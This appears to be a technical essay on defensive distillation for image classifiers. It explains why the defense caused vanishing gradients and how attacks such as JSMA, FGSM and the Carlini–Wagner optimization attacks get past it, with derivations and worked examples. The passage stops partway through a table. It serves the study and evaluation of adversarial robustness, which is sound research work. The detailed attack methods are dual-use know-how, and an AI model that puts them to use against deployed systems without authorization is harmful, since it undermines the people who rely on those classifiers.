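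One figure in the original paper is hard to reconcile with this account. Papernot and colleagues reported that the CIFAR-10 network's largest probability at T = 40 averaged 0.11, which is almost uniform across the ten classes. If the logits had grown with T, Z/T would have stayed at its ordinary size, and the soft labels would have been about as sharp as an ordinary network's outputs. Labels as flat as 0.11 would also teach the distilled network a typical difference of only about 4 between its top logit and the others (40 × ln(0.11/0.099)), while gradients below 10⁻⁴⁰ require a difference of roughly 90. The paper doesn't specify how they measured the figure, but it makes sense if they varied the temperature of a single trained network. In that case, the labels they trained on were much sharper than 0.11 suggests, and flat labels can't be why the defense stopped improving at high temperatures.

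### The derivative of the softmax

An attack that works with probabilities needs to know how each probability responds to each logit. Write S for the sum of all the exponentials, so that p_i = e^{z_i}/S. The quotient rule gives, for a class's own logit,

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_i} = \frac{e^{z_i} S - e^{z_i} e^{z_i}}{S^2} = p_i(1 - p_i)$$

and for the logit of a different class j,

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = \frac{0 - e^{z_i} e^{z_j}}{S^2} = -p_i\,p_j$$

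Both cases fit into one formula, where 1[i=j] is 1 if i and j are the same class and 0 otherwise:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = p_i\,(1[i{=}j] - p_j)$$

For the image with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse, the cat probability is 0.844. Its derivative is 0.844 × 0.156 = 0.132 with respect to the cat logit and −0.844 × 0.114 = −0.096 with respect to the dog logit. A pixel that lowers the cat logit by 1 and raises the dog logit by 1 therefore changes the cat probability at a rate of −0.132 − 0.096 = −0.228, the same value as before.

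Every entry in this table of derivatives is a product of two numbers. When one class has a probability p near 1, its own entry contains the factor 1 − p, which is near 0, and every other entry contains the probability of some other class, which is also near 0. A confident softmax therefore makes all the derivatives close to 0. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017), a paper about attacks on image-captioning programs, gives this as the reason that defensive distillation causes vanishing gradients.

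### A gap of 5 and a gap of 500

A two-class example shows how severe the problem is. If the gap between the two logits is g, the leading class has probability p = 1/(1 + e^{−g}), and the derivative of p with respect to g is p(1 − p).

An ordinary network might have a gap of 5 on some image. Then p is 0.9933 and p(1 − p) is about 0.0066, which is small but usable. After training at T = 100, the same image might have a gap of 500, and p(1 − p) is about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. Papernot and colleagues computed with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can't represent a positive value below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer would store this one as zero.

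The smaller probability rounds to zero for any gap above about 104, so the example doesn't depend on a gap as large as 500. A gap of 500 would be high for an average image, because the gap between two logits can't exceed the L1 norm of the logits, which averaged 482. The threshold of 104 comes from the number format, not from a measurement. Carlini and Wagner report only that the small probabilities round to zero in most cases and that the gradient does too.

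Dividing the logits by T brings the gap back to 5 and p(1 − p) back to 0.0066. This doesn't change the network's weights, so the network already contained the information an attacker needs. Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS, the optimization routine Szegedy and colleagues had used, makes no progress on a distilled network's ordinary loss but works once the logits are divided by T.

A derivative that rounds to zero hinders FGSM more than one that is merely tiny. FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative, so 10⁻²¹⁸ works as well as 0.2. But the sign of zero is zero, so FGSM doesn't change that pixel, and if every derivative is zero, it returns the original image.

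JSMA fails even sooner. It scores a pair of pixels by −α × β, where α is the pair's effect on the target class's probability and β is its combined effect on all the others. Because the probabilities add up to 1, any gain for the target is an equal loss for the others, so β = −α and the score is α². At a gap of about 52, α is around 10⁻²³, which the computer can store, but α² is so small that it rounds to zero. Once all the scores are zero, JSMA has no basis for choosing one pair over another.

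### Where the Jacobian argument breaks

Papernot and colleagues had argued that a high temperature makes a network less sensitive to its input, because the Jacobian contains a factor of 1/T. They derived this for fixed logits. But the logits grow, and their derivatives grow with them. Write the distilled network's logits as Z = Tz, where z has the size of an ordinary network's logits. At the training temperature,

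$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T}\,F_i\left(T\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l F_l\,T\,\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right) = F_i\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l F_l\,\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

The two factors cancel, leaving the Jacobian of an ordinary network with logits z at T = 1. Training at a high temperature therefore doesn't make the network smoother, at least through this mechanism.

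For the cat image, raising T from 1 to 10 with the logits fixed at 4, 2 and 1 shrinks the pixel's effect on the cat probability from −0.228 to −0.036, which matches the original argument. If training at T = 10 instead multiplies the logits and the pixel's effect on each of them by 10, the logits become 40, 20 and 10, and the pixel's effect on the cat probability at T = 10 is −0.228 again. Setting the temperature to 1 then shrinks that effect to about −0.00000004. So the sensitivity drops when the temperature returns to 1, a step that Papernot and colleagues expected to make no difference.

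"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" is right that the weights preserve an effect of training, but that effect is large logits, which make the network's output flat in some places and very steep in others. For example, along a straight line from an image to one of the other class, the gap between the two classes' logits might fall steadily from 5 to −5 in an ordinary network and from 500 to −500 in a distilled one. Both networks change their answer at the midpoint. In the ordinary network, the probability of the original class falls from 99% to 1% over about 92% of the line. In the distilled network, the same fall takes less than 1% of the line, and the slope at the midpoint is 100 times steeper. An attack that measures the slope at the starting image therefore finds practically zero, although the boundary is exactly as far away as in the ordinary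 network.

### Which attacks lose their gradient

Many attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and not of the probability itself, and the logarithm in that loss makes a large difference. For a class c, the loss is −log p_c, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_c)}{\partial z_i} = -\frac{1}{p_c}\,p_c\,(1[i{=}c] - p_i) = p_i - 1[i{=}c]$$

Dividing by p_c cancels the small factor in front, but the result may still be small, depending on which class the attacker uses in the loss.

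An untargeted attack tries to increase the loss on the correct class. The derivative of the loss with respect to that class's logit is p − 1, where p is the class's predicted probability, so it approaches zero as the network becomes certain. In 32-bit arithmetic it becomes exactly zero when the gap between that logit and the others reaches about 17, because the format keeps only about seven significant digits and rounds 0.99999998 to 1. The derivatives with respect to the other logits equal those classes' probabilities, which are tiny but stay above zero until the gap reaches about 104.

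A targeted attack computes the loss for the attacker's chosen class and tries to decrease it. The derivative of this loss is close to −1 for the chosen class's logit, because that class has a probability near 0, and close to +1 for the currently leading class's logit, so neither derivative vanishes. For a very confident network, the targeted loss nearly equals the gap between these two logits, so following its gradient directly reduces the gap.

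This holds only if the software computes the loss from the logits, as log S − z_c. If it computes the probability first and then takes its logarithm, a gap of 500 gives a probability of 0, a logarithm of minus infinity and a derivative of zero times infinity, which is undefined. Some programs avoid the infinity by replacing very small probabilities with a fixed minimum, but then the loss no longer changes with the logits, so its gradient is zero.

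The table shows the value that 32-bit arithmetic would store in each case, for two classes. These values come from the formulas above, not from an experiment.

| Derivative | Gap of 5 | Gap of 20 | Gap of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's probability, by target logit | 0.0066 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| Untargeted loss, by correct class's logit | −0.0067 | 0 | 0 |
| Untargeted loss, by wrong class's logit | 0.0067 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
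| Targeted loss computed from logits, by target logit | −0.993 | −1 | −1 |
| Targeted loss computed from rounded probabilities, by target logit | −0.993 | −1 | undefined |

The last two rows help interpret Carlini and Wagner's report that L-BFGS failed. L-BFGS is a targeted attack, and a loss computed from the logits should have given it a strong gradient. Carlini and Wagner attribute the failure to floating-point rounding, which suggests that they computed the loss from the rounded probabilities.

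An attacker can also avoid the softmax. The loss in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* compares logits directly, and its derivative with respect to the target word's logit is −1 until that logit exceeds every other by a chosen margin.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks in practice

In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) centre their explanation on the difference between the two kinds of attack. They picked two of the ten MNIST digits at random, trained a small convolutional network to tell them apart, and distilled it at T = 30. With only two classes, they could plot each image using its two logits as coordinates and see where an attack moved it.

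The distilled network's logits were roughly 15 times larger than the ordinary network's, a factor of only half the temperature T. The rule that logits grow T-fold is therefore approximate, and it was less accurate here than in Carlini and Wagner's measurement.

FGSM, JSMA and a version of FGSM that takes several small steps all failed on most images. The targeted versions of FGSM and of the multi-step attack succeeded, as did Carlini and Wagner's more elaborate attack. Ross and Doshi-Velez had already seen targeted FGSM get past the defense but could not explain it. Katzir and Elovici explain it with the loss derivatives above, which tend to 0 for an untargeted attack and −1 for a targeted one as T grows. They conclude that the defense works very well against untargeted attacks but cannot stop targeted ones.

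The second half of that conclusion is well supported, but the first half overstates the protection the defense gives. With two classes, the untargeted gradient is the targeted one multiplied by a tiny negative number. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, and the untargeted version adds its step where the targeted version subtracts it. In exact arithmetic, the two attacks would therefore produce the same altered image. Katzir and Elovici were surprised that the results differed, since moving an image away from one of two classes should move it into the other. The difference must come from rounding or another detail of how the software computed the loss. An attacker who corrects that computation can run an untargeted attack too.

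They also describe the targeted gradient of −1 as several orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary network's, but their own formula gives the ordinary network a targeted gradient of −0.993 at a gap of only 5.

JSMA doesn't fit their division, because it is a targeted attack but still fails. They suggest that one of the two pixels it changes at each step is meant to lower the network's confidence in the correct class, and that distillation removes the gradient for this half of the task. A simpler explanation is that JSMA differentiates the probability rather than its logarithm, so nothing cancels the small factor in the softmax derivative, and α and β both vanish.

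Carlini and Wagner found that targeted FGSM failed on distilled networks because the gradients were almost always zero. Dividing the logits by T should have restored the gradients, but the defense still held up against FGSM. Vanishing gradients don't account for this result, and Carlini and Wagner write that they cannot explain it. FGSM takes one large step, and with ten classes that step can easily end in the wrong one, so a two-class network may just be an easier target, though nobody has shown that this is the reason.

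Katzir and Elovici's broadest claim is that no defense can block targeted attacks without destroying the network's ability to learn, because those attacks follow the same loss gradient as training. The argument is incomplete, because a strong gradient only gives the attacker a direction, and the decision boundary must also be close. A network could have strong gradients everywhere and still require such a large change to each image that the attack would be useless.

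Katzir and Elovici also ran a control missing from the original paper. They trained one network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10 at a high temperature with one-hot labels, as the teacher is trained, then set the temperature to 1. They report that both networks were about as accurate and as resistant to attack as those trained with full defensive distillation, but they give no figures for the comparison. If the result holds, the teacher's soft labels contributed little or nothing, and the protection came from training at a high temperature and deploying at 1.

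### The adversarial examples stay where they were

The change of temperature at deployment can't have removed any adversarial examples, and the proof is short. For any input x′, any two classes i and j, and any positive T,

$$\frac{Z_i(x')}{T} > \frac{Z_j(x')}{T} \iff Z_i(x') > Z_j(x')$$

The softmax preserves this order, so the network gives x′ the same label at T = 1 as at T = 100.

Every altered image x′ that fools the network at T = 100 also fools it at T = 1, and vice versa. Temperature doesn't affect the distance between x′ and the original image either, so the smallest successful change to each image, the Δ(x) that Papernot and colleagues wanted to estimate, is the same at both temperatures, whether measured in L0, L2 or L∞.

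An attacker who has the weights can therefore choose the temperature. They can compute gradients on a copy of the network at T = 100, where the softmax behaves normally, and use the resulting image against the deployed network at T = 1. Nothing about the deployed system can prevent this.

The same reasoning shows that a vanished gradient is weak evidence of robustness. Multiplying the weights and biases of an undefended network's last layer by 100 requires no training and doesn't change which class the network predicts for any image. The softmax then saturates as it does in a distilled network, so an attack that differentiates the probabilities will fail on most images, but all of the original adversarial examples still work.

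The proof compares one network with itself at two temperatures, not a distilled network with an ordinary one. Those two have different weights, and training at a high temperature could in principle have moved the class boundaries further from the images. Only attacks that don't depend on the saturated softmax can show whether it did. The proof also assumes that the system acts on the label alone. A system that rejects inputs below some level of confidence would behave differently at different temperatures, though a saturated softmax would make this check nearly useless, because the network assigns very high confidence to almost every input, including those it misclassifies.

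### Gradient masking

Removing the gradients that attacks follow, without removing the adversarial examples, is now called gradient masking. The term comes from the version of *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) presented in April 2017. Four of the five people who proposed defensive distillation co-wrote that paper, which applies the term to their own method.

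The attack in "Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" trains a substitute network by sending inputs to the target and recording the labels it returns. The substitute is not distilled, so it has normal gradients, and FGSM examples made on it fooled distilled networks that resisted FGSM when it was applied to them directly. The paper uses the term "gradient masking" for defenses that make a model robust only to very small changes around its training data, and it recommends that future work aim for robustness to changes of a definite size.

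They write that such defenses "smooth the decision surface" near the training points, which doesn't quite match the arithmetic of defensive distillation. Lowering the temperature leaves the surface between classes where it was and makes the probabilities change more abruptly across it. The flat region also extends beyond the training data. Katzir and Elovici point out that the untargeted gradient disappears for any input that the network classifies correctly and confidently.

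In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel write that the defense destroys the gradients that FGSM and JSMA need "instead of reducing the model's error". By then they accepted that attackers could evade it, and they proposed a revised version.

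## The first successful attack, which restored the temperature

In a short July 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner attacked a distilled network by dividing its logits by T before the softmax. They started from JSMA, which had reached its target in 0.45% of attempts on MNIST when Papernot and colleagues tested the defense at T = 100. After Carlini and Wagner restored the temperature and made two smaller changes, the attack succeeded 96.4% of the time.

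### Two versions of JSMA

JSMA chooses pixels using two sums of derivatives, α and β, which can come from either the softmax outputs F or the logits Z. Carlini and Wagner call the two versions JSMA-F and JSMA-Z. For a target class t and a pair of pixels p and q, JSMA-Z computes

$$\alpha_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \beta_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \ne t} \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

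The attack gives each pair a score of −αβ if α is positive and β is negative, and zero otherwise, then picks the pair with the highest score. JSMA-F uses the same rule with F in place of Z.

In JSMA-F, β equals −α because probabilities add up to 1, so the rule picks the two pixels that raise the target's probability fastest. Logits have no fixed sum, so in JSMA-Z α does not determine β. Every class except the target counts equally towards β, however unlikely that class is.

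Papernot and colleagues used JSMA-F on their distilled networks, where it fails because the saturated softmax has derivatives of zero. JSMA-Z avoids this problem because it doesn't use the softmax, but Carlini and Wagner report that it also fails, for a different reason.

### A useful pixel that JSMA-Z rejects

JSMA-Z gives the same weight to logit changes of the same size, even though their effects on the network's output can differ greatly. Raising the lowest logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class with a probability of practically zero, while lowering the highest from 10 to 0 may well change the predicted class. In one of Carlini and Wagner's examples, brightening a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10, but JSMA-Z doesn't select that pixel because the logit of the least likely class would rise by 15.

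Suppose the image with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse also has a logit of −10 for a fourth class, ship. The attacker wants the answer "dog" and can brighten pixel A or pixel B.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in cat logit | −1 | +1 |
| Change in dog logit | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Change in horse logit | 0 | 0 |
| Change in ship logit | +3 | −5 |
| α | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| β | 2 | −4 |
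| JSMA-Z score | 0 (fails the test on β) | 1.2 |
| Cat and dog logits afterwards | 3 and 3.5 | 5 and 2.3 |

Brightening pixel A is enough to make the network answer "dog". JSMA-Z rejects A because it raises the ship logit to −7, although the probability of "ship" is then still only about one in 60,000. It ranks pixel B higher, even though B increases cat's lead. JSMA scores pixels in pairs, and A and B together pass both tests, with α = 1.8 and β = −2. But B cancels most of A's effect, leaving cat at 4 and dog at 3.8, so the network still answers "cat".

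Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, correct this flaw by multiplying each class's derivative in β by that class's probability. They take the weights from the derivative of the target's log-probability:

$$\frac{\partial \log F_t}{\partial x_i} = (1 - F_t)\,\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k \ne t} F_k\,\frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

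In the example, the weight on "ship" is less than one millionth. β becomes −0.84 for pixel A and +0.84 for pixel B, so the weighted rule accepts A and rejects B. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the weighted attack was faster than the original and changed fewer pixels.

The flaw doesn't stop JSMA-Z from working on ordinary networks. When Carlini and Wagner ran both versions without a limit on the number of changes, each reached a randomly chosen target every time. On MNIST, JSMA-Z needed 56 changes on average and JSMA-F needed 45. On CIFAR-10, JSMA-Z needed 58 and JSMA-F needed 110, so using the softmax can require more changes even without distillation.

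### Whether larger logits make the flaw worse

Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies the flaw because it makes the logits about T times larger. Small variations in very unlikely classes can then keep JSMA-Z from changing any pixels. *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) similarly attributes the failure of some logit-based attacks to distillation spreading the logits so far apart that an attacker can hardly change their order.

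Larger logits alone can't have this effect, however. If distillation multiplied every logit by 100, it would also multiply every derivative by 100. Pixel A would have α = 150 and β = 200, and pixel B would have α = 30 and β = −400. Every score would be 10,000 times larger, but the same pairs would pass the tests and the same pair would score highest. The order of the classes wouldn't change, so JSMA-Z would produce the same altered images as on the ordinary network and succeed just as often.

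If JSMA-Z does much worse on distilled networks, their logits must differ from those of ordinary networks in more than scale. For example, the logits of unlikely classes might respond more strongly to each pixel, relative to the logits of the leading classes. Carlini and Wagner measured only the overall size of the logits, so their measurements can't confirm this. Neither of their papers gives a separate success rate for JSMA-Z on a distilled network.

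### The three changes

The main change was to differentiate the softmax with the training temperature put back:

$$\hat{F}(x) = \text{softmax}\big(Z(x)/T\big)$$

Suppose distillation at T = 100 has turned the example's logits into 400, 200, 100 and −1,000. At a temperature of 1, the derivative of the dog probability is around 10⁻⁸⁵ for pixel A, which rounds to zero. Dividing the logits by 100 restores the derivative to 0.25 for pixel A and −0.07 for pixel B, so the attack picks A. The division also avoids the flaw in JSMA-Z, because the softmax derivative weights each class by its probability.

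Carlini and Wagner also replaced the product −αβ with the difference α − β, and searched single pixels instead of pairs. Their rule is

$$p^* = \arg\max_p\; 2\,\frac{\partial \hat{F}_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_{j=0}^{9} \frac{\partial \hat{F}_j}{\partial x_p}$$

The sum covers all ten classes, so it is always zero, and the rule just picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

They report that the difference works slightly better than the product. This is a little surprising, because with β = −α the difference is 2α and the product is α², and both rank pixels with a positive α in the same order. The improvement may come from images where no remaining pixel has a positive α. In those images, the product rule scores every remaining pixel zero, while the difference rule still picks the least harmful one. Rounding α² to zero could also matter.

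The same arithmetic explains why searching single pixels did not reduce the success rate. Papernot and colleagues had used pairs because very few single pixels passed both tests. But when the derivatives come from probabilities, any pixel that passes the test on α also passes the test on β, and the best pair is the two best single pixels. Carlini and Wagner describe the new search as 768 times more efficient, apparently meaning the number of pixels in an MNIST image, which is 784. If each pair is counted once, searching single pixels reduces the number of candidates about 390-fold.

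The attacker doesn't need to know the training temperature. Anyone who can read the logits can see how large they are and choose a divisor that brings them back to an ordinary size. Dividing by a constant was enough to restore the gradients, although Papernot and colleagues had expected no arms race.

### Results on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defense with the original nine-layer architecture and a slightly smaller learning rate. They distilled at T = 100, which had been the hardest temperature to attack. Their ordinary network classified 99.4% of the digits correctly and their distilled network 99.1%, which made them about as accurate as the originals.

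| Network under the modified attack | Targeted success | Average pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled at T = 100 | 96.4% | 36.4 |
| Not distilled | 86% | 45 |

The attack changed an average of 36.4 pixels, about a third of the 112 that the original evaluation allowed. Carlini and Wagner checked that the attack also worked at the other temperatures from 1 to 100.

They conclude that the distilled network is no more secure than the ordinary one, but warn that this is "not an entirely fair comparison", because they had modified the attack to work against distilled networks. The divisor may be one reason the comparison is unfair. The paper doesn't specify which temperature the attack used on the ordinary network. If they also divided that network's logits by 100, all ten probabilities would have been close to 0.1, and the softmax derivative would have weighted every class almost equally.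 That would have brought back the flaw in JSMA-Z, and in the four-class example the attack would again choose pixel B.

The 86% figure is therefore weak evidence that distillation makes a network easier to attack. The 96.4% figure doesn't depend on the comparison, and it shows that the 0.45% figure was low because JSMA-F failed to find adversarial examples, not because few existed.

### The fast gradient sign method

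Papernot and McDaniel published a favourable result for the defense the same month, in a report dated 19 July 2016. FGSM with ε = 0.3 fooled their undistilled MNIST network 88.03% of the time. They then attacked networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100, crafting an adversarial example from each of the 10,000 test images. The success rate fell as the temperature rose, to below 1.5% at T = 100.

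Even 1.5% may overstate the attack's success. A distilled network misclassifies roughly 1% of the test digits without any attack, so if Papernot and McDaniel counted every wrong answer as a success, most of the successes were errors the network would have made anyway. Their report doesn't mention dividing the logits by T, and without that step the gradient FGSM uses is almost zero.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, later looked at the altered images themselves. They distilled networks at T = 50 on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers, and on notMNIST, a set of letters in different typefaces. On MNIST and notMNIST, the FGSM images were usually identical to the originals because the gradients had rounded to zero. These images didn't fool undefended networks either. When Ross and Doshi-Velez used altered images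 made on another network, the apparent robustness disappeared.

*TEAM* (2020) also found that distillation worked very well against FGSM, JSMA and DeepFool, but did little against its own attacks, which avoid the softmax gradient.

### Why FGSM still failed after the division

Dividing the logits by T repaired JSMA but not FGSM. Carlini and Wagner could not explain the difference, and no later paper appears to have explained it.

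The result is puzzling for the same reason as the failure of JSMA-Z. If a distilled network's logits were exactly T times those of an ordinary network, dividing them by T would recover the ordinary logits, and FGSM would produce the same images on both networks. If FGSM still fails, training must have changed something besides the scale of the logits.

However, it's hard to tell how large the effect is. Carlini and Wagner give no success rate for this test, and the report they cite, by Papernot and McDaniel, doesn't describe the division. Carlini and Wagner also define FGSM as a targeted attack, and that version was unreliable even without a defense. On their ordinary MNIST network, it reached a randomly chosen target for only 42% of images and never reached the hardest target, although they searched for the best ε each time.

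Ross and Doshi-Velez found that targeted FGSM works on distilled networks with ten classes, even without dividing the logits. Their result may differ from Carlini and Wagner's partly because the two groups counted successes differently. Ross and Doshi-Velez measured accuracy, so any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, while Carlini and Wagner counted only the chosen class. If a large single step changes the network's answer from 7 to 3 when the target was 8, the attack succeeds by the first measure and fails by the second. One could test this explanation directly by running FGSM with the logits divided by T on both networks and reporting both measures.

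Training at a high temperature may also make networks somewhat more robust. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025) gives a reason it might change more than the scale. At a low temperature, the training gradient mostly separates the correct class from the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. At a high temperature, it pushes the image's internal representation away from all the wrong classes more evenly.

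They trained a larger image classifier, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 at several temperatures, without distillation, and attacked it with an L∞ limit of 8/255. One attack was Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM steps and keeps the total change within the limit. The other was a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Training temperature | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Carlini–Wagner |
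|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

Xuan and colleagues treat the PGD column as evidence of robustness. They ran both attacks at a temperature of 1 and argue that this leaves the gradients at full strength, but a temperature of 1 saturates the softmax of a network trained at T = 100. The two attacks had the same perturbation limit, so at T = 100 at least 57% of the test images had adversarial examples that PGD missed. The jump from 0.56% to 91.09% between temperatures of 10 and 30 also looks more like gradients rounding to zero than a gradual gain in robustness.

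The rise in the last column, from 19.19% to 37.32%, could be a real improvement, but the Carlini–Wagner attack in this experiment was weak. At T = 1, it left 19.19% of the images correctly classified, while PGD left none. Repeating PGD with the logits divided by the training temperature would have been more informative.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, did adjust the temperature during their attacks, though on text classifiers and without distillation. Sharpening the softmax of a trained film-review classifier raised its accuracy under a character-swapping attack from 20% to 66% without changing its answers on unaltered reviews. Most of this gain disappeared when the attacker corrected the temperature. Even so, they report that raising the temperature during training made their classifiers somewhat more robust to attacks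 not used in training. If the same is true of image classifiers, it could explain some of FGSM's failure after the division.

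## How the Carlini–Wagner attacks work

Dividing the logits by T made JSMA work again but not FGSM, and attackers could use this trick only after noticing that the logits were too large. In August 2016, a month after publishing it, Carlini and Wagner released three attacks that don't need it. Each attack uses optimization to search for the smallest change to the image, measured in L0, L2 or L∞, that makes the network choose the target class. The revised version of the paper, from March 2017, describes the whole method for targeted attacks.

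### The L-BFGS formulation

For an image x and a target class t, the problem for L2 is

$$\text{minimise } \|x' - x\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that } C(x') = t \text{ and } x' \in [0,1]^n$$

where C(x') is the class the network picks. The condition on [0,1] keeps every pixel between black and white. The condition on the class is the difficult one. An image is either "dog" or it isn't, so the condition gives an optimizer no hint of whether a small change has helped.

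Szegedy and colleagues had dealt with this in 2013 by replacing the condition with a penalty. In Carlini and Wagner's notation, they solved

$$\text{minimise } c\,\|x' - x\|_2^2 + \text{loss}_{F,t}(x') \quad \text{such that } x' \in [0,1]^n$$

The loss is the cross-entropy for the target class, −log F_t(x'), and L-BFGS does the minimising. The constant c balances a small change against a low loss. If c is too large, the image hardly changes and keeps its original label, while a c that is too small produces the target label but changes the image more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved the problem repeatedly with different values of c. They describe this as a search for the smallest c that works, but since c multiplies the distance, the closest adversarial example should come from the largest c that works. They also note that the method would be exact for a convex loss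 but is approximate for a neural network.

Carlini and Wagner kept this structure but moved the constant to the other term:

$$\text{minimise } D(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The Carlini–Wagner attacks minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ), where x is the original image, δ is the change to it, and D is the distance between the original and changed images. A larger c favours reaching the target class over keeping the change small. Carlini and Wagner used the function f in place of the cross-entropy, and chose it by comparing seven candidates.

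### Seven candidate objectives

Carlini and Wagner wanted a function f for which f(x') is zero or negative exactly when the network assigns x' to the target class. Several of their candidates use the hinge, (z)⁺, which equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Others use softplus(z) = log(1 + exp(z)), a smooth version of the hinge.

Three of the candidates use the softmax outputs directly:

$$f_2 = \big(\max_{i \ne t} F_i - F_t\big)^+$$

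$$f_3 = \text{softplus}\big(\max_{i \ne t} F_i - F_t\big) - \log 2$$

$$f_4 = (0.5 - F_t)^+$$

f₂ measures how far the target's probability is behind the leader's, and it is zero once the target leads. f₄ is zero once the target has half the total probability. This is slightly stricter than the definition, because with ten classes a probability of 0.4 can be enough to win.

Two more candidates also start from the softmax output but take its logarithm. f₁ is a cross-entropy loss, and f₅ is a logarithm of the target's probability. Neither formula, as printed, meets the paper's own definition. The sign of f₁ is reversed, so minimising it would push the image away from the target. f₅ takes the logarithm of a quantity that is never positive, so it never has a finite value. The first version of the paper wrote both formulas in terms of the correct class, and the errors may have arisen when Carlini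 and Wagner rewrote them for the target class. Carlini's doctoral dissertation, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (2018), contains the same two formulas. Carlini (2024) turned the list of candidates into a test in which language models have to find the wrong equations.

The last two candidates have the same form as f₂ and f₃, with logits in place of probabilities:

$$f_6 = \big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i - Z_t\big)^+$$

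$$f_7 = \text{softplus}\big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i - Z_t\big) - \log 2$$

### How the seven compared

Carlini and Wagner tested every candidate on 1,000 instances, using a binary search over 20 values of c and 10,000 optimization steps for each. The table gives their MNIST results for randomly chosen targets. They report that the candidates ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

| Objective | Success rate | Mean L2 distance of successes |
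|---|---|---|
| f₁, cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| f₂, hinge on probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |
| f₃, softplus on probabilities | 44% | 3.47 |
| f₄, target's probability below 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| f₅, logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| f₆, hinge on logits | 100% | 3.47 |
| f₇, softplus on logits | 100% | 3.53 |

The low average distances for f₂ and f₃ are misleading because they leave out the images on which the attack failed. With the hardest target for each image, the average for f₂ falls further, to 2.93, but its success rate falls to 18%. With f₆, the attack succeeds on every image even for the hardest target, at an average distance of 6.03.

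All three objectives that use raw probabilities failed on about half the images, even though these networks had no defense. When softmax outputs are close to 0 or 1, their derivatives are small even without distillation. Taking a logarithm, as f₁ and f₅ do, can cancel the factor that makes them small.

The paper's summary of these results doesn't match them very well. It describes cross-entropy as the worst objective and says the best and worst differ in quality by a factor of three. But cross-entropy succeeded every time, and its average distance was only 25% larger than that of f₆. The summary may be left over from the paper's first version, in which cross-entropy did have the largest average distance, 2.03 against 1.11 for the best objective.

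The distances are also useful only for comparing objectives. Carlini and Wagner's final L2 attack, which uses a form of f₆, averages a distance of 1.76 on MNIST, about half the figure here, and they don't explain the difference.

On an undefended network, f₆ is only about 3% better than f₅. Using logits matters more after distillation, because rounding in the softmax can then make f₅ unusable but doesn't affect f₆.

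### The margin loss

The attacks use f₆ with one addition:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The difference inside the loss is the logit margin with its sign reversed. It is positive while another class leads, zero at a tie, and negative once the target leads. κ (kappa) limits how far the loss can fall. With κ = 0, the loss stops falling when the target ties with the leading class, and from then on only the distance matters. With κ = 5, the loss keeps falling until the target leads by 5.

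Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they want the closest adversarial example. Larger values produce images that the network misclassifies more confidently, so these images are more likely to fool a different network too. The code Carlini (2016) released in *nn robust attacks* takes a network without its softmax layer, so the attack uses the logits directly.

### What the constant c does

Take the image with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse, and suppose the attacker can change only one pixel. Brightening it by δ lowers the cat logit by 5δ and raises the dog logit by 5δ. Cat's lead over dog is then 2 − 10δ, and the two classes tie at δ = 0.2. With κ = 0, the attack minimises

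$$\delta^2 + c \cdot \max(2 - 10\delta,\, 0)$$

Before the tie at δ = 0.2, the slope of this expression is 2δ − 10c, so the minimum is at δ = 5c if that is less than 0.2. At c = 0.03, the attack fails because it stops at δ = 0.15, where cat still leads by 0.5. At c = 0.04, it reaches the tie. A larger c doesn't move the minimum any further, because beyond the tie the loss is flat and the distance keeps growing.

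Cross-entropy, by contrast, never reaches zero. If we leave out the horse, the cross-entropy for dog is log(1 + e^{2−10δ}), which keeps falling as δ grows, so making "dog" more certain always lowers it further. The table gives the value of δ that minimises each version.

| c | Margin loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
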